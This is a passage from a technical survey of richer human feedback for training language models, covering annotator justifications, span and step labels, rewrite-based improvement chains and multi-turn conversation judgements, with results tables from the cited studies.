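In 2025, HelpSteer3 had more success with a reward model that writes an analysis of the responses before scoring each for helpfulness and ranking the pair on a six-point scale. HelpSteer3 trained the model by reinforcement learning, with a penalty equal to the total distance between the model's numbers and the human ones. If people scored the responses 4 and 2 and gave the pair a ranking of 2, and the model answers 4, 3 and 3, the penalty is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. The penalty doesn't depend on what the analysis says, so the model can use whatever reasoning leads to the right numbers.

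The table compares it with an ordinary reward model trained on the same dataset. RM-Bench tests whether a model detects subtle errors and ignores style, and JudgeBench tests whether it can distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

| Reward model | Starting model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs a score only | Llama-3.3-70B | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| Writes an analysis first | Llama-3.3-70B | 72.5% | 53.4% |
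| Writes an analysis first | Nemotron-Super-49B, already trained to reason | 82.7% | 75.1% |

Writing an analysis made the ordinary Llama model much worse, leaving it barely better than guessing on JudgeBench. It worked only with a starting model that could already reason. The team didn't train a score-only model from that same reasoning model, so the table doesn't show how much of the benefit came from writing and how much from the better starting model. Averaging 32 analyses raised the figures in the last row to 84.0% and 78.6%. Even a single analysis takes more than 100 times as much computation as an ordinary score, which is a drawback for using this kind of judge in RLHF.

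Together, the two experiments suggest that reasons can help a judge, but that copying people's short summaries is a poor way to teach it to reason.

### Adding the explanation to the preference loss

Just and colleagues use explanations to train the chatbot itself. Write e for the explanation. By the chain rule of probability, the chance of seeing both the preference and the explanation is

$$P(A \succ B,\, e \mid x) = P(A \succ B \mid x)\; P(e \mid x,\, A \succ B)$$

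Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum. The researchers use DPO for the first part and put a weight γ on the second:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(\Delta) - \gamma\log\pi(e \mid x,\, A \succ B)$$

Δ is the gap that DPO computes. The second term trains the same language model to produce the explanation when told that A beat B and asked why. The hope is that learning to explain preferences will also improve the chatbot's ordinary answers, even though it doesn't have to explain anything to its users.

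Without a small weight, the explanation term would dominate the loss. If the model gives each word of a 50-word explanation a probability of 30%, that term is about 60 before weighting, while the DPO term starts at 0.69.

#### The theory

Just and colleagues also offer a theory of when explanations help. They measure the value of an explanation by how much it helps someone predict the preference after reading the prompt and both responses. An explanation is most valuable when it reveals the preference and a guess from the prompt and responses alone would tend to be wrong. The tenant's query is a good example, because a reader who doesn't know about leases could easily pick B.

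They then derive upper bounds on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data. With n labels, the bounds are

$$\text{with explanations: } \sqrt{\tfrac{2s^2}{n}\big(I(\theta;Z)+\delta+\eta\big)} \qquad \text{without: } \sqrt{\tfrac{2s^2}{n}\big(I(\theta;Z)+I(\theta;S\mid Z)\big)}$$

Here θ is the trained model, s reflects how widely the loss varies, and I(θ;Z) is how much the model has learned about the labels. Without explanations, the bound also includes I(θ;S|Z), what the model has memorised about particular prompts and responses. Explanations replace this term with δ, the memorisation that remains, and η, the irrelevant material in the explanations. If both are small, the model needs fewer labels.

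The assumption behind η is very strong, because it requires that anyone who knows which response won can almost predict the explanation. A preference between two responses carries at most one bit, so the explanation can carry at most 1 + η bits. A dataset within this limit would have about two explanations, one for each outcome, and neither could be as specific as "B says to skip the rent". The theorem is also about a model that reads the explanation and predicts the preference, whereas the loss above trains a model to do the reverse. So although the theory is a useful way to think about informative reasons, it doesn't explain the experimental results.

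#### The results

Just and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on 12,000 pairs from each of two datasets, UltraFeedback and Orca. With GPT-4o as the judge, ordinary DPO needed about 9,000 Orca pairs to beat the starting model around 60% of the time. DPO with explanations needed about 3,000, and its win rate later rose above 66%. In direct comparisons, it beat ordinary DPO more than 60% of the time on both datasets. Its answers were less than a fifth as long on Orca and about 37% shorter on UltraFeedback, and it was slightly more accurate on trivia questions.

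The content of the explanations mattered. When the researchers shuffled the explanations among the pairs, the resulting model won less than 1% of comparisons with the original. When they reversed the explanations' meaning, it won 10%. Both tests are extreme, because they train the model to write irrelevant or false statements. A better control would give ordinary DPO extra training on the chosen responses, to check whether any sensible text stabilizes it. The results for ORPO, a related method that already trains on the chosen responses, partly address this. ORPO with explanations won 55% of comparisons, to 43% for ORPO without them.

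The model learned faster from general explanations, such as "clearer and more direct", than from detailed ones. Just and colleagues suggest that general reasons recur across many pairs, so the model can reuse them. A detailed reason, such as the advice not to skip the rent, applies to few other prompts, while "more concise" applies to thousands. Much of the early gain may therefore have been in style.

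Language models generated all of these explanations. Mistral generated most of them itself, after the researchers specified which response had won, and Llama 3 and Phi-3 generated others for comparison. Explanations produced this way can't contain anything about the annotator's thinking beyond the label, so the gains must come from information about good answers already in the small models, or from steadier training. The gains are good evidence that the loss function works, but only weakly support asking people to write reasons.

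### What justifications reveal about a dataset

Developers can also read justifications to check what their annotators reward. HelpSteer3-Preference has 40,476 comparisons, and its annotators were asked to give reasons of 10 to 50 words. Wang, Zeng and colleagues searched these reasons for words associated with five qualities. Words about correctness, such as "accurate" and "missing", appeared in 49.4% of justifications, words about clarity and structure in 49.5%, and words about length or detail in 31.2%. Words about correctness were more common in science and maths (62.4%) and in code (55.1%).

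The figure for length may be a concern, because the guidelines say that length should rarely affect the choice unless the responses are otherwise tied. But it may also overstate the effect of length, because the word list includes "detailed" and "thorough", which an annotator might use to praise a complete answer. Someone would have to read a sample of the explanations to see how annotators used these words.

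The counts also depend heavily on the method. The team has published two keyword counts for the older HelpSteer2 justifications, both using the same word list. It also had a language model classify the justifications.

| Quality mentioned | Keywords, 2024 count | Keywords, 2025 count | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 11.0% | 39.2% | 77.5% |
| Correctness | 12.9% | 67.7% | 61.4% |
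| Coherence | 3.5% | 66.5% | 30.3% |
| Verbosity | 4.0% | 46.5% | 23.6% |
| Complexity | 0.6% | 17.1% | 8.0% |

The 2024 count seems far too low for texts of about 100 words. The 2025 count is higher than the language model's for every quality except helpfulness, probably because words such as "list" and "clear" also appear in sentences about something else. Comparisons between datasets are also unreliable, because the HelpSteer2 justifications are more than twice as long as the newer ones and so contain more of every kind of keyword.

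Reading individual justifications can reveal problems that a count would miss. When Wang and colleagues cleaned the HelpSteer2 data, they found that in 7.6% of justifications, the annotator never said which response was better. In some of these, the annotator said the two responses were equal, although the form had no tie option. The researchers dropped these justifications, which are direct evidence that the forced choice was hiding ties.

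Reasons are especially useful when people want different things. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in five countries. In each comparison, an annotator picked the best of four responses, and in about 103,000 of them (44%) the annotator also explained why. One annotator praised a response for its "measured advice" and for recognising that children develop at their own pace. The researchers had people audit the explanations for quality.

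For the first turn of each conversation, a model wrote three responses, prompted to reflect different values, which were shown alongside a default response. The paper illustrates the need for this variety with a user who says "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would prefer a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If someone picks the religious reply, their stated reason can show whether they wanted the faith or just the warmer tone, which a label alone can't. A developer can then decide whether to offer this user more religious replies or only warmer ones.

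An earlier dataset, PRISM, collected open-ended feedback mostly at the end of a conversation. Zhang, Milli and colleagues expect reasons for single comparisons to be easier to use in training than this feedback, and cite the loss from Just and colleagues as an example of how to use them. At least 10 people judged each of 2,582 prompts in Community Alignment, so researchers could also use the reasons to study why votes split, which matters because an even split over a response's length calls for a different remedy from one over religion.

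### Checking a model's reasons against people's

Human justifications can also be used to check the reasons given by reward models that write critiques. A test of accuracy counts a reward model as correct if it picks the response people preferred, even if it did so only because that response was shorter. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) therefore measures "rationale consistency", which is how well a model's reasons match the ones people gave. The measure appears to be reliable, since scores hardly depended on which language model did the matching (R² = 0.983), and reward models ranked similarly on creative writing judged by a different group of annotators (correlation of 0.85).

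Researchers disagree about what should count as a match. *EnGRICH* (2026), which trains reward models with human critiques, uses GPT-5.5 to turn the human feedback on each pair into a checklist. It then extracts the claims in the model's critique and pairs them with items on the list. If the critique makes a claims, the checklist has h items and the matches add up to M, the score is

$$F1 = \frac{2M}{a+h}$$

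*R-Align* (2026) instead uses a model to check whether the critique identifies the factors that decided the human expert's verdict, with instructions to ignore generic comments.

Suppose the human checklist for the tenant's query has three items: B's advice breaches the lease, A mentions the photos, and A is clear. A critique that praises A for the photos, its clarity and its politeness matches two items and scores 4/6, or 0.67. A critique that mentions only that B's advice breaches the lease scores 2/4, or 0.50. The F1 score therefore ranks the first critique higher, although it missed the serious problem. R-Align's test should rank the second higher, but the test relies on a language model to identify which of the expert's points were decisive.

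When annotators haven't given reasons, developers can at least check whether a machine-written reason supports the human choice. *RationalRewards* (2026) does this for image generation. A model sees which image a person preferred and writes a reason for that preference. The researchers then hide the preference, show the model only the instruction and its own reason, and ask which image the person preferred. They keep the reason only if the model's answer matches the human choice. This removes vague or contradictory reasons, but it can't remove a persuasive reason that had nothing to do with the person's choice.

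### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often can't observe what caused their own judgements, and instead report whatever seems a plausible cause. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings in a row. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned its position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

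Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues went further in 2005 with an experiment on what they call choice blindness. They showed people pairs of photographs of faces, asked which face was more attractive, and sometimes secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. Participants missed most of the swaps and explained choices they hadn't made. Some cited details that only the rejected face had.

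Annotators could easily do the same. The HelpSteer2 annotators' lean towards the second response may partly come from favouring whatever they read last, but an annotator swayed by this would be unlikely to give the order as a reason. Wang and colleagues also found that only 1.4% of justifications mentioned agreement with the user's views or writing style, and took this as a sign that their guidelines had kept annotators focused on substance. The low figure may equally mean that people don't notice flattery, or don't admit to it. Annotators had also just rated each response for correctness, coherence and three other qualities, so they already had a list of acceptable reasons to use.

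But Nisbett and Wilson themselves accepted that people report causes accurately when the cause is noticeable and plausible. For an annotator who knows the law, advice to break a lease is a noticeable and plausible cause of a preference. Stated reasons should therefore be most reliable for factual errors and least reliable for tone, length and order. A reader can also check an annotator's claim about the lease against the response, but can't check someone's taste in faces.

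A reason can also be useful even if it didn't cause the choice. The HelpSteer3 guidelines tell annotators to avoid phrases such as "I think that", so annotators write arguments about the responses more than reports of their own thinking. If an annotator disliked B's tone and only then noticed the rent problem, "B breaches the lease" is still a good reason to prefer A, and a reward model should learn it. The objection is more serious for audits, because a developer who wants to know whether annotators reward flattery needs to know what actually caused their choices.

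Developers can look for that cause by editing the responses. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for reward models. It takes a proposed reason for a score, such as "gives the steps in order", then adds that feature to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The reason passes if adding the feature raises the score and removing it lowers the score. For one reward model, reasons proposed by GPT-4o passed both tests only 36% of the time, and those from a smaller model trained on the results of such tests passed 48% of the time. Some reasons may have failed because the edits changed other things too, but many plausible explanations of a judgement are evidently wrong.

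The edits also led to a way of correcting reward models. He and colleagues found six superficial features that one reward model seemed to favour, including padding and overconfident wording. They added such features to rejected responses and retrained three reward models on them. On a benchmark of tricks that fool reward models, the two weaker models' scores rose from about 70% to 78 or 79%, compared with 75 or 76% after retraining on the same amount of general preference data. The third model started at 77% and gained only one point.

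The same test would work on people. A developer could delete the advice to skip the rent from B and ask new annotators to compare the edited response with A. If the original annotators rejected B because of the breach of the lease, B's share of votes should rise sharply. If the share barely moves, they probably had some other reason, whatever they wrote.

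## Asking annotators to mark where a response is good or bad

An annotator could highlight the sentence in B with the advice to the tenant to skip the rent, instead of explaining why B loses. The highlight is a span label, which marks a stretch of a response as good or bad. A step label does the same for one step of a maths solution or one moment of a robot's movement. Some forms add attribute checkboxes, a fixed list of reasons that annotators can tick for each mark. For B, an annotator might mark the first sentence as good and the second as bad, then tick "weak advice" for the second.

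### Which part earned the verdict

A single verdict on a long response doesn't show which part earned it. In DPO, the score of a response is a sum with one term for each token (a word or part of a word):

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \beta\sum_t \log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}$$

When an annotator rejects B, the loss pushes every term down equally hard, in both the good first sentence and the bad second one. Reinforcement learning has a similar problem because the reward model usually gives one score at the end of the response.

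Training can eventually correct this, because itemised lists will also appear in chosen responses. A mark, like a written reason, does so with fewer labels, and reduces the number most when responses are long and mix good parts with bad ones.

### Scoring each segment

Span labels entered RLHF with *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023). The researchers had crowdworkers mark faults in a small model's paragraph-long answers to factual questions. They then trained a separate reward model for each of three kinds of fault:

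| Fault | What the reward model scores | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent | Each part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons | 0.3 |
| Incorrect, or impossible to verify from the source passages | Each sentence | 0.5 |
| Missing information | The whole answer | 0.3 |

During reinforcement learning, the relevance and fact models give a segment +1 if they find no fault and −1 if they find one. The language model receives this score as soon as the segment ends:

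$$r_t = \sum_k w_k R_k(\text{segment ending at } t) - \text{drift penalty}$$

If the models score B correctly, its first sentence gets a reward of 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. Its second sentence has two relevant parts and a false claim, that the tenant will come out even, so it gets 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.1. This is much less, but the language model would still get slightly more reward by adding the second sentence than by stopping after the first.

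The balance between the reward models therefore matters a lot. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance model, answers became 76% longer and copied large amounts of text from the source passages. Without the fact model, the answers were direct but often made up. Developers can also adjust the chatbot's style by changing the weights. Raising the relevance weight from 0.3 to 0.4 gave shorter answers that were less complete and contained more factual errors.

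The researchers compared this method with ordinary RLHF using pairwise preferences from the same group of workers. On 200 test questions, workers found fewer factual errors in the new model's answers. They judged its answers more complete on 39 questions (19.5%) and less complete on 19 (9.5%), with the rest tied. They preferred its answers overall on 61 questions (30.5%) and the ordinary model's on 49 (24.5%). The lead in overall preference could easily be chance, but the lead on completeness is less likely to be.

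Ordinary RLHF was also a weak baseline. Its reward model picked the answer workers preferred only 57.2% of the time, while the three fault models were right 70 to 78% of the time on their own tasks. This may mean that specific faults are easier to judge, and so to learn, than overall quality. But with a better reward model, ordinary RLHF might have matched the method that used the fault models.

A smaller experiment on toxic text gives cleaner evidence that location matters. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 with scores from Perspective, a program that rates toxicity. One version got a single score at the end of its text, while the other got a score after every sentence, equal to the text's toxicity before that sentence minus its toxicity after it. The sentence scores add up to the single score, apart from a constant, so the two versions differed mainly in when the reward arrived, though the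 researchers also tuned the drift penalty separately for each. The single score reduced average toxicity from 0.192 to 0.130, and the sentence scores reduced it to 0.081. Perspective supplied all the scores, so the experiment didn't test how well people mark spans.

Splitting quality into named attributes can also make a reward model less accurate. Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, trained reward models on people's ratings of about 5,000 generated images. Some models predicted the rating directly, while others first predicted up to 12 attributes, such as distortion or whether the objects matched the prompt, and combined them into a rating. The direct models matched people's ratings better, even before accounting for the cost of the extra labels. Other AI models supplied the attribute labels, so labelling errors may partly explain the result. Attributes did help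 in an artificial test where the researchers knew exactly which ones determined the rating. With real annotators, a list of checkboxes can easily leave out something they care about.

### Rewriting the disliked spans

Marks can also guide a rewrite, so no reward model is needed. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, December 2025) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's long answers to difficult questions about a document, such as a news article or a restaurant review.

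In a pilot, three annotators explained their marks in their own words, and the researchers turned these reasons into 39 checkboxes. Four new annotators then highlighted what they liked and disliked in pairs of answers, ticked reasons for each mark, and chose the better answer. Across 277 responses, they marked an average of 4.7 disliked spans and 0.5 liked spans per response, and ticked an average of 3.8 reasons per span. The spans covered about 115,000 words in total, or nearly 80 words each on average.

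The same Llama model then revised each response, using the marks, the reasons and the source document. It dealt with one disliked span at a time, from left to right. The result is an improvement chain, a series of versions in which each one fixes one more complaint:

$$a^0 \prec a^1 \prec a^2 \prec \dots \prec a^*$$

Each version is preferred to the one before it, so a response with five disliked spans gives five preference pairs. The 277 responses gave 1,303 pairs. In the tenant example, a chain starting from B might keep the itemised list and replace only the sentence about the rent, so the two versions would differ only in the sentence that matters.

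CH-Wang and colleagues trained the model on several kinds of pair and had people compare the resulting models. They report Elo ratings, where a 169-point lead means winning about 73% of the time. The intervals in the table are for the difference between each model's rating and the best model's.

| Training pairs | Number | Elo, human judges | 95% interval for the difference | Elo, GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
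| None (starting model) | 0 | 1383 | −305 to −71 | 1355 |
| Ordinary comparisons of two responses | 277 | 1465 | −247 to −4 | 1376 |
| Original and first edit | 277 | 1525 | −183 to +52 | 1435 |
| Original and full rewrite | 277 | 1612 | −155 to +52 | 1617 |
| Stepwise edits, reduced sample | 277 | 1620 | −120 to +105 | 1602 |
| All stepwise edits | 1,303 | 1634 | – | 1629 |

Stepwise edits beat ordinary comparisons, but the size of the lead in the human judgements is very uncertain, with an interval running from a 51% win rate to an 81% win rate. People made 263 comparisons between seven models on 40 prompts, or about 13 for each pair of models. GPT-4 made 2,898 comparisons, and these gave a larger gap of 253 points.

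The intermediate steps may not add anything. Stepwise edits finished only 22 points ahead of full rewrites, well within the margin of error. The extra pairs also seem to have hardly mattered. In the control with equal numbers of pairs, cutting the number from 1,303 to 277 lowered the rating by only 14 points.

Training on only the first edit worked less well than training on the reduced sample of stepwise edits, although both used 277 pairs. First edits always fix the earliest fault in a response, while the reduced sample covers faults throughout. That variety probably helped, though the gap between the two models is clear only when GPT-4 is the judge.

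Improvement chains are also awkward to train on. Ordinary DPO sometimes made the model collapse when the two versions were nearly identical, so the researchers used a related loss designed for such pairs. They also note that a later version may not be better overall, because a half-revised answer can be inconsistent in style or purpose.

All of these results come from an 8-billion-parameter model, and CH-Wang and colleagues say it's unknown whether the method would improve the strongest models. Those models make fewer obvious mistakes for annotators to mark, and can probably find many of those mistakes without help.

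### What came from the marks and what came from the rewriting

The 147-point gap between ordinary comparisons and full rewrites can't be credited to the marks alone, because the full rewrites also gave the model a new and probably better response to learn from. Ordinary comparisons used only two responses the model had already written. The researchers didn't train a model on rewrites made without marks, which they would have needed to separate these effects.

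Other work suggests that rewriting responses can improve a model a lot even without human marks to guide the revisions. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024), which also introduced the loss used for the improvement chains, pairs made from such AI revisions improved Llama-3-8B-Instruct the most out of four comparable preference datasets.

Some evidence also suggests that knowing where an error is helps a model correct itself. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) used maths solutions in which people had labelled the first wrong step. Models rescored their own solutions after reading a critique by GPT-5, which hadn't seen the human labels. The rescoring favoured a correction when the critique pointed inside the step people had marked, but this effect disappeared when the critique pointed elsewhere. Giving the models a correct reference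 solution didn't help them find the error.

The marks should therefore help most with faults that the reviser would otherwise miss. A small model asked to improve B might polish the wording and leave the advice about the rent unchanged, but it is unlikely to do that if an annotator has highlighted that sentence and ticked a reason. For repetition or clumsy phrasing, simply asking the model to improve the response may work just as well.

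A direct test would have the same model rewrite the same responses with the annotators' marks, with marks moved to random places, and with no marks. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest related tests, such as leaving out the checkboxes so that the reviser has to guess what was wrong, or having a language model do the marking. If rewrites without marks were just as good, developers would not need annotators to mark responses.

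### Annotators mark different spans

All four annotators judged the same 100 items, so CH-Wang and colleagues could measure agreement. Agreement was moderate on which response was better, with a kappa of 0.47, and negligible on exact spans and their attributes. The researchers don't see the differences in marking as active disagreement, because they hadn't asked annotators to mark everything. Each person may have left out marks that they would have accepted from someone else. The researchers treat the variation as information about the range of people's preferences.

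Translation research supports part of this explanation. In *Error Span Annotation* (2024), annotators judged translations with and without an error that the researchers had added. They marked more errors in the version with the added error only 54% of the time, or 70% with a more detailed method called MQM, which suggests that they often left the added error unmarked. If two annotators each independently mark half of all errors, both will mark a given error 25% of the time and only one will mark it 50% of the time, even if they would agree that it's an error.

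In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether people accept marks they didn't make. When professional translators marked errors independently, their marks overlapped little, with a score of 0.31 to 0.35, where 1 means identical marks. But when translators saw someone else's marks, they kept 62 to 67% of them unchanged and deleted only 21 to 25%. They kept 81 to 83% of their own.

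Some of this acceptance was deference, because the translators also kept 13% of fake marks in Chinese–English translations and 25% in English–German ones. If we roughly correct for this by assuming that they kept real marks they didn't endorse as often as they kept fake ones, then the translators endorsed about 56% of marks in each language pair, plus some of the 12 to 13% that they changed.

So annotators probably endorse many marks they didn't make, but they also reject a fair number. They may endorse a smaller share for long answers than for translations, because a mistranslation is usually a mistake no matter who reads it, while the checkboxes for long answers include "I just disagree with it" and complaints about tone. CH-Wang and colleagues could test this by showing each annotator the others' marks, mixed with some fake ones.

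Counting only exact matches also understates agreement. In Wu and colleagues' study, two workers rarely chose the same boundaries, but they agreed on whether there was a relevance fault for 83% of sentence parts, and on whether there was a factual fault for 92% of sentences. About 48% of sentence parts in the study's training data had a relevance fault. People marking at random at that rate would agree about half the time, so 83% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.66. The workers had passed a qualification test and were looking for defined faults, which makes agreement easier.

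Missing marks do more damage when training a reward model that scores segments than when rewriting responses, though wrong marks harm both methods. The reward model's training data labels every unmarked sentence as correct. If a third of sentences contain an error and annotators mark half of those, a fifth of the sentences labelled "no error" are faulty. Rewriting uses only the marks that annotators made, so missing a fault only loses a chance to improve the response.

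### Marks from simulated annotators, users and language models

Karalus (2024), in *Tell me why*, tried step labels on three simulated walking and running robots. The annotator compares two short clips and also marks the moments that mattered for the choice. During training, a program measures how strongly each moment affects the reward model's score, and the loss compares this with the marks:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}} + 0.25\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{marks}} + 0.23\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}$$

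The last term encourages the reward model to rely on only a few moments. These marks show that a moment was important, but not whether it was good or bad. When the annotator made no mistakes, all three robots learned faster on average with the marks, but the result was conclusive only for Hopper, a one-legged robot. The robots reached the same final performance with or without the marks. The method also gave clear gains in several tests where the annotator made human-like mistakes.

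However, a program did all the annotation. It chose clips using the true reward and picked the important moments by analysing a controller that had already learned the task. A person watching a robot fall might not know which earlier movement caused the fall, so these results show what good step labels could do but don't test whether people can provide them.

Users may also mark responses unintentionally through their replies. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) had a language model read engineers' replies to a coding assistant and label the assistant's previous work. A reply such as "No, revert it" would lead to a negative label. Excluding opening requests, 20.0% of the labels were negative and only 3.5% were positive, since people rarely praise code that works.

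Learning less from the rejected work mostly made the assistant worse. Halving the weight of that work lowered the average score on three coding benchmarks from 41.8% to 35.1%, and removing the work gave 37.2%, though reducing its weight to 0.8 raised the score to 44.4%. Each span covered everything the assistant had done for one request, so a rejected span could still contain a lot of good code. The team got better results with a loss that treats neutral work as ordinary training text, raises the probability of approved spans and lowers that of rejected ones, without needing a second response for comparison. On one of the benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, the model trained this way solved 59.8% of problems, compared with 54.2% after ordinary fine-tuning.

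Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TEXT2GRAD*, used GPT-4o to mark responses. For each response, GPT-4o reasons about its quality, writes a critique, and lists the good and poor spans that the critique supports. They trained a smaller model to do the same, then used its marks in reinforcement learning. Each token gets +1 in a good span, −1 in a poor span, and 0 elsewhere, so unmarked passages aren't treated as correct.

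| Method | Summaries (overlap with a human summary) | Code (problems solved) | General questions (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score per response | 0.262 | 62.5% | 32.4 |
| Text2Grad without the reasoning | 0.275 | 59.2% | 28.6 |
| Text2Grad | 0.291 | 66.1% | 34.7 |

On code and general questions, marks made without the reasoning gave worse results than a single score, so finer feedback doesn't help if the marks are poor. Adding more marks didn't help either. When the researchers labelled about 70% of the tokens in the summaries instead of about 30%, the overlap score fell to 0.196, because many of the extra labels were on words that had little to do with quality.

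Human feedback on the summaries gave an overlap score of 0.286, almost the same as GPT-4o's 0.291. At least by this measure, a language model can replace people for marking faults in summaries of Reddit posts. This is an easy case because a summary can be checked against the original post, while the tenant's query comes with no source to check a response against.

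## Comparing whole conversations instead of single replies

Suppose the chatbot had answered the tenant by asking, "Which country are you in, and did you sign an inventory when you moved in?" This reply, Response C, looks unhelpful next to Response A, which recommends sending the photos and perhaps going to small claims court. The tenant then says they live in England and signed an inventory that mentions the stain. The chatbot explains that the landlord should have put the deposit in a protection scheme, that these schemes offer to settle disputes for free, and that the inventory is the evidence to send. This is better advice than A's, but an annotator who read only the first reply would not have seen it.

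Developers can ask people to judge a conversation in three ways:

| Query | What the annotator sees | What one label covers |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the last reply | A conversation so far, and two candidates for the next reply | That reply |
| Judging every reply | A conversation as it goes on, with a judgement at each turn | One reply at a time |
| Whole-conversation judgement | One finished conversation to rate, or two to compare | All the chatbot's replies together |

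### How developers usually collect the data

According to Lambert, developers normally ask for a preference only on the last reply. When they ask at every turn, the conversation usually continues from the chosen reply, as it did in Anthropic's 2022 dataset. Each turn can then become a separate training example, with the conversation so far as the prompt, so a ten-turn conversation gives ten examples. Lambert warns that this can bias the data if developers aren't careful. One risk is that people who have long conversations count for more than people who ask one question.

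Continuing from the chosen reply also hides where the rejected one would have led. If the annotator picks A, the tenant never answers C's question and the advice about the deposit scheme never appears. An annotator who underrates questions will keep rejecting them, so the dataset will contain few conversations that show why that was a mistake.

Lambert also discusses whether the person who writes the prompts should judge the replies, a question he traces to the researcher John Schulman. The prompt writer knows what they wanted, but may reward a chatbot for agreeing with them. It's hard to separate the two jobs in a live conversation, because someone has to answer the chatbot before the conversation can continue.

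### Questions that look like poor answers

Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, argue that judging replies one at a time can be harmful. A chatbot should usually answer directly, but it may do better to ask a question if it lacks information. A rater can't easily tell which is better without seeing how the user responds and what the chatbot does next. They also give the example of a seller who names a very high price, which looks like a mistake but may be the first step in a successful negotiation.

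The argument depends on how badly annotators predict the rest of a conversation. An annotator who could predict it would judge C correctly straight away, and guidelines could tell annotators to value useful questions. But the prediction also depends on the chatbot, because C's question is worth asking only if the chatbot knows about deposit schemes and uses the tenant's answer.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, designed a label based on the next two turns of the conversation instead of a forecast of them. An annotator answers the chatbot's clarifying question and sees its final answer before comparing the question with a direct answer. Several annotators label the same prompt because they may mean different things by it. For example, "football" means different sports to different people, so a direct answer will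 suit only some of them.

The researchers simulated this procedure instead of running it with people. They used factual questions for which human annotators had already recorded one or more acceptable answers, and treated each answer as what one user wanted. With k users, the score of a clarifying question q is the share who end up with the right answer:

$$\text{score}(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[\hat y_i = y_i]$$

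Here y_i is the answer user i wanted and ŷ_i is the one they got. If three users mean three different things, a direct answer can score at most 1/3, while a question that separates the three meanings can score 1. If the model asks the question but then answers two of the three users incorrectly, the question also scores 1/3. Ties go to the direct answer, so the model doesn't learn to ask needless questions.

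They trained three models to ask a question every time, then used DPO to improve the questions. One version used labels from an ordinary reward model trained on 3.8 million judgements of single replies, and the other used the scores above. The table gives F1, which measures how well the model's answers matched the ones users wanted.

| Model's behaviour and training | Llama 2, 7B | Llama 3, 8B | Gemma, 7B |
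|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, before DPO | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, labels from the ordinary reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, labels from the next turns | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Labels from the next turns beat the ordinary reward model's by 4.4 to 5.6 points. However, the lead was larger on questions that people had classed as unambiguous (6.7 to 7.3 points) than on ambiguous ones (2.5 to 5.0), which is odd if the models were learning to resolve ambiguity. This is probably because GPT-4 played the users in the test and knew the answer each one wanted. The researchers threw out any of its replies that contained the answer, but the remaining replies could still give hints, which a real user asking a factual question usually can't do. Real users can help with questions like C, because tenants know where they live.

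The researchers also trained models that could choose whether to ask a clarifying question. With next-turn labels, the Llama 2 version asked one 56% of the time and scored 24.3, compared with 21.3 before DPO. Its choices matched whether it could answer correctly without help 61.9% of the time, compared with 55.4% for asking at random equally often. They matched people's judgements of which users' questions were ambiguous only 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices. The labels seem to have trained the model to ask when asking would help it answer correctly, more than when a person would find the user's question ambiguous.

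### Which method tells chatbots apart

Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, compared five ways of having crowdworkers judge chatbots:

| Method | What the worker does |
|---|---|
| One bot, every reply | Chats with a bot and marks whether each reply is engaging, human-like or interesting |
| One bot, whole conversation | Rates the bot from 1 to 5 at the end of the same chat |
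| Two bots, every reply | Chats, picks one of two bots' replies at each turn, and continues from that reply |
| Two bots, whole conversations | Reads a conversation that someone else had with each bot, and picks a bot |
| Two bots, self-chat | Does the same with conversations in which each bot talked to itself |

In the chats, the worker played an assigned character and opened with "Hi!", and each side spoke six times. The researchers tested four chatbots. The main one was BlenderBot, with 2.7 billion parameters. The others were the same model without its minimum reply length, a version about a thirtieth of the size, and a model as large as the main one that had not been fine-tuned on dialogue. The table shows how often the main BlenderBot beat each of the others when workers said which they would prefer for a long conversation. For the one-bot methods, the researchers calculated this by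 repeatedly sampling ratings of both bots.

| Main BlenderBot against | Two bots, every reply | Two bots, whole conversations | Self-chat | One bot, every reply | One bot, whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum length | 74% | 77% | 82% | 55% | 58% |
| Smaller model | 49% | 56% | 55% | 59% | 60% |
| No dialogue fine-tuning | 93% | 70% | 66% | 64% | 71% |

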